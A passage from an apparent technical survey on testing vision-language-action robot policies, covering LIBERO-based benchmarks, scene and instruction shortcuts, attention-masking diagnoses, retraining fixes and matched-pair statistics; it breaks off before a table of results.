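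The final reaching policies formed two sets, one trained with the penalty and one without. The rank correlation between this score and the policies' reward on colours new to both networks was 0.80 in one set and 0.89 in the other. For the same kind of network's accuracy on familiar colours, the correlations with that reward were only −0.17 and −0.11. The score works mainly because it measures how well the encoder locates the cube. Calculating it requires some labelled images, but only about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a reaching policy.

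Dittadi suggests using the score to discard weak encoders before training any policies. The shift used to compute the score need not exactly match the one in the final test, because results for new colours, the new shape and the real robot were related. But the score measures only whether the cube's position can be recovered from the image. A policy that ignored the position and went to a fixed spot would do badly however good its encoder was.

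### What success on the sphere proves

The random positions in training rule out "go to a fixed spot", and the sphere rules out "go only to cube-shaped things". Several other rules remain possible, including "go to the object", "go to the coloured patch" and "go to whatever stands out from the floor", because they all send the finger to the same place when only one object is in view.

Going to the sphere is correct if the task is to reach whatever object is present. If the task is to reach the cube, the result shows only a preference, as with the red ball and blue cube earlier.

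Another possible explanation of the result is that the encoder did not represent shape. Its training images varied the cube's colour, position and rotation but never its shape, so training did not require it to. It may have encoded the sphere as a cube in the same place, much as it encoded unfamiliar colours as familiar ones. If so, the policy received inputs like those in training, and its success does not show that it can tell objects apart.

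A reaching policy may handle new objects better if a mask marks the target's pixels in the camera image. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) compares this with showing the policy a picture of the object to grasp. With the picture, success fell from 62% on training objects to 28% on new ones. With the mask, it was 89% on training objects and about 90% on new ones. But a separate detector has to choose which object to mask, so a full test has to check the detector as well.

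A reaching test can show whether a policy goes to the target or to whatever stands out only if the scene contains something else that stands out. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses a CausalWorld task in which a target and several distractors lie at random positions. If the finger touches a distractor first, the episode ends with no reward, so a policy cannot do well by going to any object it sees.

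A tester could add a sphere to the scene for the older policies too, but their encoders were trained on only one object at a time, so a failure might mean that the encoder had merged the two objects into one wrong position. To detect this, the tester can check whether the finger ends up closest to the cube, the sphere or the midpoint between them. A cleaner experiment would train the encoder on scenes with two objects and the policy on scenes with only the cube, and then add the sphere. If the finger went to each object about half the time, the policy would have learned to reach an object but not to choose between them.

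## Reaching for a named object: moving it, removing it or asking for another

To find out whether a policy reaches for the object named in its instruction, a tester can keep the instruction and move or remove the object, or keep the scene and ask for a different object. Two benchmarks from October 2025 used both methods on VLAs trained on LIBERO. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including four versions of OpenVLA.

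### Removing the object or the instruction

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm moved almost as before and grasped the salad dressing. They give no counts for these tests.

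In the first test, the policy grasped at an empty place, so it did not check for the named object before reaching. The test does not show where the arm would go if the bottle stood somewhere else. No reach is correct when the object is missing, but the policy has no example of staying still because the demonstrations always show the robot completing a task.

A meaningless instruction has no correct response either, but testing a policy with one shows how much of the task it can infer from the scene. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank and found that OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did almost as well on one group of tasks as it had with instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a similar test on three policies. They used LIBERO's four main suites, which have ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite the arm picks up a bowl from varying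 places, and in the Object suite it picks up various groceries. The Goal suite has ten different tasks in a single scene, and the Long suite has tasks with two steps. The table shows success rates.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | normal | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | normal | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
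| π0 | none | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | normal | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | none | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

Outside the Goal suite, the arrangement of objects usually identifies the task, and OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success without an instruction. The ten Goal tasks share a scene, so without an instruction a policy can only pick the right one by chance. A policy that always performed the same task perfectly would score 10%, which is almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored. However, Fei and colleagues report a marked drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, which is hard to explain given the shared scene in the Goal suite.

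These results show that a familiar scene can be enough for a policy to select the task, but not that the policy ignores an instruction when it has one. Testing that requires an instruction that conflicts with the scene's usual task.

### Moving the object or asking for another

If the tester moves the object, or asks for another object that is present, the robot has a correct action that can be scored. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene only slightly lowered the success rates of five of the ten models in LIBERO-Plus, but moving the target lowered them sharply.

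Rewording the instruction had a fairly small effect. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5% with reworded instructions and to 77.1% with changed layouts, which included both added objects and moved targets. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 61.0% and 70.4% respectively. Changing the arm's starting pose lowered success far more, to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and 6.6% for π0.

Fei and colleagues then asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, and success fell almost to zero. In all five episodes they illustrate, the robot performed the scene's original task. For example, when they asked for the butter, it put the alphabet soup in the basket. They concluded that the models had coped with reworded instructions largely by ignoring them.

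In LIBERO-PRO, models that scored above 90% on the original tasks fell close to zero when objects changed places or the task changed. One exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of episodes on the Goal suite with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

The LIBERO-PRO scores for changed tasks need correcting. Chen and colleagues found that the released test code gave the policy the original instruction while the simulator checked whether it had completed the new task. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would therefore have failed. They fixed the code and tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, with 500 episodes per condition.

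| Suite | π0.5: original | π0.5: swapped positions | π0.5: new task | GR00T-N1.7: original | GR00T-N1.7: swapped positions | GR00T-N1.7: new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 93.6% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| Object | 98.6% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 34.2% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Long | 91.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

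The large drops remain after the correction, but both policies still complete about half of the new tasks in the Spatial suite.

### Telling a scene shortcut from an instruction shortcut

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two shortcuts that can lead an arm to a familiar place. An arm using a scene shortcut goes where the scene's usual task would take it, whatever the instruction. An arm using an instruction shortcut goes to where the requested object was in training, wherever the object is now.

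Swapping two objects does not show which shortcut a policy uses, because both lead to the requested object's old place. A tester can distinguish them by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object. Suppose the scene's usual task is to pick up the soup, and the tester asks for the orange juice. A policy using the scene shortcut reaches for the soup. One using the instruction shortcut reaches for the place where the juice stood in the scenes where it was the requested object in training. A policy that looks for the juice reaches for the juice itself. The test can distinguish all three only if they reach for different places. In the Object suite, the requested object always stood at one of two places during training, so many of the possible requests would not meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues therefore used five pairs of scene and request that did.

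The table shows where the gripper first closed. The few episodes not included in it ended elsewhere. Each test had 100 episodes for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA and 200 for the others.

| Policy | Swap: old place | Swap: requested object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
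| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 look almost identical in the swap test. In the new-request test, OpenVLA-OFT always followed the scene, while π0 almost always followed the instruction but went to where the object had been. Both would have success rates close to zero, but Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all models ignore their instructions fits OpenVLA-OFT and not π0.

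The labels describe a policy's usual behaviour rather than a fixed rule. SmolVLA mostly followed the scene, but in 30 episodes it went to the place where the requested object had been during training. π0.5 mostly followed the instruction, but in 36 episodes it went to the scene's usual target.

### How many of π0.5's reaches to count

π0.5 was the only one of the six to reach the moved object in the swap test, in 42 of 200 episodes. Even this count may be too generous. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object on a spot where other tasks had trained the arm to go, so the arm could have arrived there out of habit. Zhang and colleagues' stricter criterion excludes reaches in those two tasks, which leaves 28. When they repeated the test, they counted 43 reaches, or 29 by the stricter criterion.

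The stricter criterion keeps all 200 episodes in the denominator, although 80 of them can no longer count as reaches. The rate is 14.5% (29 of 200), or 24% if only the 120 episodes that can count are included. Habit also seems unlikely to explain the 14 excluded reaches. In the other three tasks, the gripper never first closed at the spot that other tasks had used. It should sometimes have done so if the arm tended to go there regardless of the object.

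The average also hides large differences between objects. In a longer run on all ten Object tasks, π0.5 reached the moved object in 22% of 500 episodes. All of these reaches involved just four objects:

- the cream cheese, in all 50 of its episodes
- the butter, in 50%
- the alphabet soup, in 42%
- the orange juice, in 28%

The barbecue sauce and the cream cheese were both moved 22 cm, but the arm never reached the sauce. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the failures, and a test with only one object could have given any result from 0% to 100%, depending on the object.

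### How often the robot does the old task instead

Fang, Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, from requests that are possible in a LIBERO scene but differ from the scene's usual task. Some of its 50 tasks involve objects that had only been in the background, some involve objects absent from the LIBERO training data, and some have two steps. For each policy, they measured how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often the robot completed the request. They also measured these two rates for the scene's usual task. The table shows averages across the four groups of tasks.

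| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed request | Touched old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the old task far more often than the requested one, so most failures were not due to a loss of skill.

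Touching the object at any time is a looser measure than first closing the gripper on it, and one episode can count as a touch for both objects. For π0 on the tasks with background objects, the two touch rates add up to 108%. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on three of the four task groups and measured the first close. The rate was 30.3% by first close and 39.3% by touch on the tasks with background objects, 7.4% and 11.4% on those with other groceries, and 15.5% and 20.7% on those with unfamiliar objects. The success rates in the two papers differed by less than half a percentage point in each group, so the difference in reaching probably comes from the measure rather than the policy.

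LIBERO-CF also does not fully separate the two shortcuts. On its tasks with other groceries, π0 completed the old task in 45.0% of episodes, yet in Zhang and colleagues' new-request test it never went to the scene's usual target. This is probably because the requested object's position in training was often the same as the usual target's. A policy using the instruction shortcut would then reach the usual target by coincidence, and the benchmark would count this as following the scene.

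Another test removes the old target from the scene and leaves the requested object where it is, so the policy can still carry out the instruction, which it cannot do when the requested object is removed. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The old target itself must therefore have drawn the arm in some episodes, because removing it would have made no difference if the policies had relied only on the rest of the scene or a remembered place. Even with the old target gone, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of episodes.

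### How far the object moves

A policy may still reach an object that has moved only a little. In LIBERO-PRO, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units (20 and 40 cm, if the units are metres).

Zhang and colleagues tested reaches at different distances. They moved a bowl, a box of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new places each and left the training places empty, so that no other object there could attract the arm. The table covers 40 episodes for each of the two shorter distance ranges and 100 for the longest. It includes the six policies above and two more, APT and RSS (a retrained version of π0.5), which other researchers trained in ways meant to improve their use of language.

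| Policy | Reached, moved less than 20 cm | Reached, 20–30 cm | Reached, more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| APT | 100% | 67.5% | 12% |
| RSS | 100% | 100% | 46% |

π0.5 can reach a named object that has been moved a short distance, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arm first heads for the familiar place and then corrects its course if it sees the object nearby. This would also explain why π0 and π0-FAST reached some objects after small moves but almost none after large ones. Reaching an object after a small move is therefore weak evidence that the policy used the instruction and the image together to choose its destination.

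If the arm can correct its course by up to c, the minimum useful move rises from the earlier s + e (the success distance plus the hand's usual stopping error) to about s + e + c. For π0.5 on these tasks, c seems to be at least 20 cm.

The distance at which reaching fails also depends on the objects. In a similar test with ten groceries, π0.5 reached 179 of 200 objects that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 16 of 143 (11%) that had moved 20 to 30 cm, compared with 55% in the table.

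Newer policies are not always better. TurboVLA, from 2026, had the highest LIBERO score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at 97.7%, but it followed the scene instead of the request in every episode of the new-request test. When objects in the Object suite changed places, RSS reached 78.8% of them, compared with 22.0% for the π0.5 it was built on and 12.4% for APT. APT did slightly better than π0.5 when the request changed.

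### Tracking the wrong object

An arm that returns to a familiar place may be replaying a recorded movement without using its camera, or it may be using the camera but heading for the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues examined this in 381 test episodes with π0.5, altering the instruction or the scene in each. A person watched each episode and compared it with the original task, the altered task and the other tasks in the training data.

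| Suite | Probes | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture of tasks | Followed the change | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 69% of the probes, the robot performed the original task, another trained task or a mixture of the two. In 27% it followed the change at least approximately, and in 4% it moved with no recognisable aim. In most of the failures, therefore, the robot appeared to pursue the wrong goal competently.

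A second person independently labelled 117 of the probes and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar. For GR00T-N1.7, 73% of the behaviour was familiar and 14% followed the change.

These percentages depend on which probes the researchers chose. Some changes were mild enough that a familiar movement was still correct, such as rewording the description of an object's location or moving the target by 10 cm. Excluding these two kinds, familiar behaviour accounts for 87% of the remaining 291 probes.

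The probes in the Goal suite give further evidence that π0.5 responds to language. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the instruction at once, the robot performed a different trained task in 21 of 30 episodes. The scene was the same, so a policy that ignored the instruction should have kept to the original task. In the Spatial suite, however, the robot kept to the original destination in all 30 episodes in which the instruction named a new one.

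The Object probes show how the arm uses its camera. When two objects swapped places, the arm still reached for the original location in 25 of 30 episodes, but when the target moved by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30.

In nine further probes, Chen and colleagues combined the two changes. They kept the instruction the same, swapped the requested object with another, and then moved that other object 10 cm from the requested object's training position. A policy that blindly replayed its training motion would move the hand to the training position, and one that followed the instruction correctly would move it to the requested object. In all nine probes, the hand went to the wrong object at its new position.

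This rules out blind replay in those episodes, because the arm adjusted to something the policy could only have detected by sight. It also shows that a smooth, visually guided reach is not evidence that the policy has chosen the right object. The instruction stayed the same, so the nine probes cannot show whether the scene or the instruction led the arm to that part of the table.

### Results on real robots

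Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real UR5e arm. A policy trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout and in 19 of 20 with a reworded instruction. It succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions and 4 of 20 with swapped objects.

Fang, Feng and colleagues tested π0.5 on another real arm. For most scenes, they trained it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others, then ran ten trials per instruction with the objects in random positions. In a scene with three identical cups, the most common training task was to pick up the middle one. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left cup, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right cup.

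The robot did much better when the objects had different names. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta on the table, the common task was to pick up the Coke. The robot reached for the Sprite in all 10 trials when asked for it, and for the Fanta in 9 of 10. π0.5 therefore does not always fail almost completely, as it did in LIBERO. The real-robot tests differed from LIBERO in several ways, including the robot, the pretraining data and the demonstration of each less common task, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

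The robot could also fail to stop after finishing the requested task. After training on putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often put both on the tray when the instruction mentioned only the apple. The gripper goes to the requested object first, so a test that records only the first reach would count such an episode as correct.

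## Tracing a failure to its cause

If the arm still goes to the cube's old position after the cube has moved, there are at least three possible explanations. The policy may fail to locate the cube in the image, it may locate the cube but not use its position, or it may use the position but give more weight to a location learned in training. The arm's movement can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to measure or change something inside the policy, or change its training data.

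### Reading information out of a policy

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the numbers inside a network. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They kept the scene the same but requested an object other than its usual target. Both policies still mostly went for the usual target, even though the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly.

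Information can be present in a policy without affecting the arm. Suppose a network stores the requested object as a number h₁ and the familiar scene as a number h₂, and then computes

action = 0 · h₁ + 1 · h₂

A probe that uses h₁ always identifies the requested object, but changing h₁ never changes the action. Researchers train the probe separately from the policy, so it can detect information that the rest of the network does not use.

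These probes also used the part of the network that processes the instruction, which names the object. Their accuracy therefore shows that training had not erased the name, but not that the policy had found the object in the image.

Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5's internal state was linked to what the robot did. They took 45 episodes in which the robot had responded to an altered instruction by performing a different trained task, and compared the internal state in each with the states that the suite's ten trained instructions produce in the same scene. In 34 episodes, the closest state was the one for the task the robot performed. Matching the wording of the instructions alone identified that task in only 22. The internal state therefore seems to reflect the choice of task, but this evidence is correlational.

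Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each type of input contributes to the action. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the instruction's share was 26% to 28%. An input with a small share can still determine where the arm goes. Jiang and colleagues say their analyses do not establish the cause of the failures.

### Two routes from the instruction to the action

Testing for a cause means changing the flow of information and watching the arm. π0.5 is a transformer, a type of network that splits its input into tokens. Each patch of the image is a token, as is each word or part of a word, and further tokens stand for the actions being computed. Tokens exchange information through attention. Token i gives every token j a score sᵢⱼ, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum of the information vⱼ that the tokens hold:

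aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Information from the instruction can reach the action tokens by two routes. On the image route, it passes through the image tokens and could highlight the patches that show the named object. On the direct route, it goes straight to the action tokens and could supply a memorised location.

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the policies could still find a named object after it had moved. They measured the attention from the words of the object's name to the image patches showing it. Across nine objects, π0.5's attention to these patches averaged 6.4 times the average for the whole image, but fell to 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. For π0, the figure was only 0.8 with the correct name. π0.5 therefore appears to locate the moved object, while π0 does not. This difference in attention was present before either policy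 was trained on LIBERO.

### Blocking one route at a time

To find out whether π0.5 uses this information, Zhang and colleagues masked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero throughout the network, leaving the image and instruction unchanged. They used the test in which the requested object swaps places with another, where the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Image route blocked | Direct route blocked |
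|---|---|---|
| The policy does not find the object | no change | no change |
| It finds the object but does not use its position | no change | no change |
| It uses the position, but the direct route overrules it | fewer reaches | more reaches |

The attention measurements matter because masking cannot distinguish a policy that fails to find the object from one that finds it but ignores it. The next table shows the results for π0.5, with 200 episodes per condition.

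| Route blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 uses the object's present position. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the training place, so this route had been drawing the arm back there. Blocking both routes left only 4 reaches, so the extra reaches depended on the image route.

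The table uses the stricter count described earlier. With the direct route blocked, this count excludes another 40 reaches that ended where other tasks had trained the arm to go, so the table shows more completed tasks than reaches.

With the direct route blocked, the hand still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. When the object is in its training position, both routes lead to the same spot, so the policy hardly needs the direct route. A researcher who tested only familiar scenes could have concluded that the direct route did almost nothing.

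### What masking may disturb

The policy was never trained with a route blocked, so a drop in reaches could result from general damage. But when the experiment was repeated with the image route blocked, the hand still reached the object in 213 of 250 original scenes. General damage would also not explain why blocking the direct route increases reaches.

Masking a token also increases the weights of the others, because attention weights have to add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Blocking the direct route could therefore have helped simply by giving the image more weight.

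This is probably not the whole explanation. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the direct route open but gave it the instruction for a different object, while the image route kept the correct instruction. When the task was to pick up the alphabet soup, this reduced closes at the soup's training place from 29 to 9 of 50 episodes and raised reaches from 21 to 41. Masking had the same effect. The content of the instruction on the direct route therefore matters, as well as its weight.

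In a task with orange juice, the direct route received another object's instruction and the image route received none. The hand went to that other object's training location in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when neither route received an instruction. An instruction on the direct route can therefore send the hand to the location the policy learned to associate with that instruction.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the two routes are not fully separate. The instruction tokens already contain information from the image when the action tokens draw on them. Image tokens may also carry information that leads the arm to a location from training.

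The results for π0 show how a mask can produce a false improvement. With its direct route blocked, the hand still went to the training place in 198 of 200 episodes, as expected of a policy that cannot find the object. With its image route blocked, the gripper first closed at the other place where LIBERO's training tasks had put their targets in 72 episodes. The requested object happened to be there in 31 of them. Under a looser criterion, these 31 would have counted as new reaches, although the policy had probably just switched from one training place to the other.

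### Using the diagnosis to correct the arm

If the direct route overrules the image route, then strengthening the image route and weakening the direct one should bring the arm closer to the object. Zhang and colleagues built a method called Pathway-Separated Guidance on this idea. π0.5 produces each chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment. Let v_I be the velocity with the image route blocked and v_D the velocity with the direct route blocked. The method replaces v with

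v + a(v − v_I) − b(v − v_D)

where a = 5 and b = 1. For the image route, it blocks only the main camera's access to the names of objects.

Suppose, in one dimension, that positive velocities point to the moved object and negative ones to its old place. If v = −2, v_I = −3 and v_D = 1, the image route contributes +1 and the direct route −3. The corrected velocity is −2 + 5 × 1 + 3 = 6, which now points to the moved object.

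Strengthening the whole instruction can have the opposite effect and move the arm further towards the old place. For example, if the velocity without any instruction is 0 and the instruction's total contribution is −2, amplifying that contribution makes the velocity more negative. When Zhang and colleagues applied Fang, Feng and colleagues' method for strengthening the whole instruction to π0.5, reaches for the moved alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50.

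On the ten Object tasks with swapped positions, the new method raised π0.5's reach rate from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen a and b using some of the test episodes, but the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in episodes that shared no task or starting state with the ones used for that choice.

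The method did not retrain the policy, so the policy must already have had the skill to complete many of the tasks it had been failing. The gain also depended on whether the policy could find the object. Reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but reaches for the barbecue sauce stayed at 0. The attention from the sauce's name did not single it out in the image. With π0, the method produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes. Failures on one benchmark, even by one policy, can therefore have different causes.

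### Replacing the policy's internal state

Another way to test for a cause is to give the policy an internal state from a different task. In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction and stores the result in a cache, which the action tokens use. Every time the policy computed new actions, Chen and colleagues replaced this cache with one from the opening image and instruction of another task whose target was also in the scene. They tested 50 pairs of tasks, with four episodes each.

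When the original task's cache was replaced with another task's, the hand ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes. This never happened in the control episodes, which kept the original cache. A similar replacement in GR00T-N1.7 redirected the hand in 121 of 200 episodes and in none of the controls. The state that the action tokens use can therefore determine where the arm goes.

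For π0.5, 25 of the 50 pairs were redirected in all four episodes and 21 in none. The effect therefore depends mostly on which tasks are involved, and the figure of 109 does not mean that each replacement had about an even chance of working.

The replacement also changed much more than the choice of task. It contained image information from the other scene, so the experiment cannot show whether the words or the picture redirected the arm. It stayed fixed at the opening moment, so the policy had no up-to-date view. The robot completed the original task in all 200 episodes without the replacement, but never completed either task with it.

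Chen and colleagues ran a narrower test on the 45 episodes described earlier, keeping the image fixed and replacing the cache for a single computation. They measured whether this shifted the predicted actions in the direction of the expert's movement for the substituted task. The cosine between the shift and the expert's movement, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, averaged 0.44 for that task and 0.18 for the others. Only the instruction differed, so the wording does affect the direction of movement. But the test measured predicted actions, not where an arm ended up.

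### Why the training data allow the shortcut

A diagnosis should also predict which training data would fix the fault. Chen and colleagues describe the problem using conditional entropy, the uncertainty about one thing that remains once another is known. For a task T and a cue x, it is

H(T | x) = −Σ p(x, T) log₂ p(T | x)

summed over all tasks and values of the cue. In LIBERO, H(T | instruction) is close to 0 bits, and so is H(T | scene) outside the Goal suite. For the ten Goal tasks, which share a scene, H(T | scene) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if the tasks are equally common.

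H(T | instruction) should be low, because an instruction is supposed to identify the task. But each instruction also comes with almost the same movement every time, which is a problem. Let A be the place the hand has to reach. If the soup is always in the same spot, H(A | instruction) is also 0, and a policy can fit the demonstrations without looking for the soup.

Now suppose the soup stands on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the rest, with the same instruction. H(A | instruction) rises to 1 bit, while H(A | instruction, scene) stays at 0. A policy that uses only the instruction is right at most half the time, so training favours a policy that also uses the scene.

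### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

If this account is right, more demonstrations of the same kind should not help much. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. In every suite, the success rate with swapped positions or a new request stayed at least 34 percentage points below the rate on the original tasks.

They then created demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement. To do this, they mirrored or shifted the objects in a scene, transformed the hand's path to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept only the successful replays. They also trained the policy on each demonstration and its altered counterpart in the same update. Average success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%, with the same number of training steps and examples per step. The new data alone raised it to about 56%, so the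 pairing contributed little.

An early version of the data used the front-to-back mirroring mentioned earlier, and success on the original Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The instruction no longer determined the movement, and the policy apparently could not tell from the image which movement was right. When the researchers also shifted the mirrored scenes, success on the original tasks recovered to 97%. But success with swapped positions was still under 2%, so it was not enough for the image to show which movement was right.

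Each policy in the real-robot experiment trained on 400 demonstrations. The single-layout policy described earlier used 100 per object, and two others used 25 per object in each of four layouts. The four-layout data raised success with objects in new positions from 3 to 30 of 40 trials, and adding the paired training raised it to 35. In the original layout, success fell from 40 to 37 of 40 trials.

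The extra layouts broke the link between an instruction and a place, but they also gave the arm practice at reaching more of the table, which could improve its results even if the policy had never used the shortcut. A useful control would cover the same places with more objects, each kept in a fixed spot. If a policy trained on that data still failed when an object moved, practice at reaching those places could not explain the gain from the extra layouts.

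Retraining π0.5 reduced only one of its two faults in the Spatial suite, which is some evidence for the diagnosis. When asked for a new destination, the original policy completed the old placement in 29 of 30 episodes, and the retrained policy did so in 3. But when the instruction named a different object, the retrained policy still picked up the usual bowl. The new data had varied where destinations stood, but every Spatial instruction still named the same bowl. The researchers had also trained different parts of the network in the two policies, but that does not readily explain why only one fault improved.

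### Tracing behaviour to individual demonstrations

When nobody knows which cue is responsible, a tester can look for the demonstrations that do the most harm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* presents a method for this called CUPID. It runs the trained policy for a number of episodes and scores each one +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates how the expected score J would change if one demonstration had slightly more weight in training. If ε is the extra weight, the demonstration's influence is

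dJ/dε at ε = 0

A negative value means that giving the demonstration more weight would make the policy worse, so removing it should help. The method estimates these values without retraining the policy for every demonstration. According to the dissertation, it can separate misleading correlations from useful ones using only the outcomes of the episodes.

In the dissertation's bookshelf example, a white background may prompt a horizontal pull when a vertical one is needed. A tester would look for harmful demonstrations among the horizontal pulls against white. If a policy retrained without them pulled vertically when a book was stacked on top, the background would be the likely cause. The tester should also train a policy with the same number of demonstrations removed at random, because a smaller dataset can also change a policy's behaviour.

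## Running matched trials and judging the differences

Every comparison so far uses counts of episodes, and part of the difference between any two counts is due to chance. Suppose an arm reaches the cube in 14 of 20 episodes with the usual tablecloth and in 10 of 20 with a new one. The second set may have had harder starting positions, or a policy with partly random actions may have happened to fail more often. If the true success rate is 70% with both cloths, the difference between two separate sets of 20 episodes has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 14 percentage points. A gap of 20 points or more would then occur by chance about one time in five.

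A matched pair removes much of this luck. The tester runs the same task twice, from the same starting state and with the same random seed, and makes the change in only one of the two episodes. Let Y₁ be 1 if the episode with the change succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Y₀ be the same for the episode without it. Over n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / n

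The covariance is zero for separate episodes but usually positive for matched ones, because a difficult start tends to be difficult both times. A positive covariance makes the estimate more precise without requiring extra episodes. Pairing gains nothing if the outcomes are uncorrelated, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out in a study of an economic simulation.

### How LIBERO-MAX matches its episodes

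If the change comes partway through, two episodes that started the same way may already differ by then. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) solved this by replaying actions. In each of its 8,000 pairs, the first episode runs without the change while the software records every action. The second starts from the same state and repeats those actions until the hand first comes within 18 cm of a chosen object. The change then happens and lasts until the episode ends. The two episodes are identical until the change, so any difference in outcome arises after it.

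The researchers took 5,600 cases from LIBERO-Plus and 2,400 from LIBERO-PRO, choosing them without looking at any policy's results. The scenes and instructions in these cases are already altered, so the comparison measures the effect of a further change, not the full gap between training and test.

The fourteen policies tested were eight VLAs, five world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will develop, and one hybrid. All of them did worse with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

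In some episodes the hand never came close enough to trigger the change. The average still includes these pairs, because leaving them out would give each policy a different set of cases. This makes the average drop slightly smaller than the drop among episodes where the change happened.

### Which changes hurt most

Each of the eight changes has 1,000 pairs. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points, across the fourteen policies.

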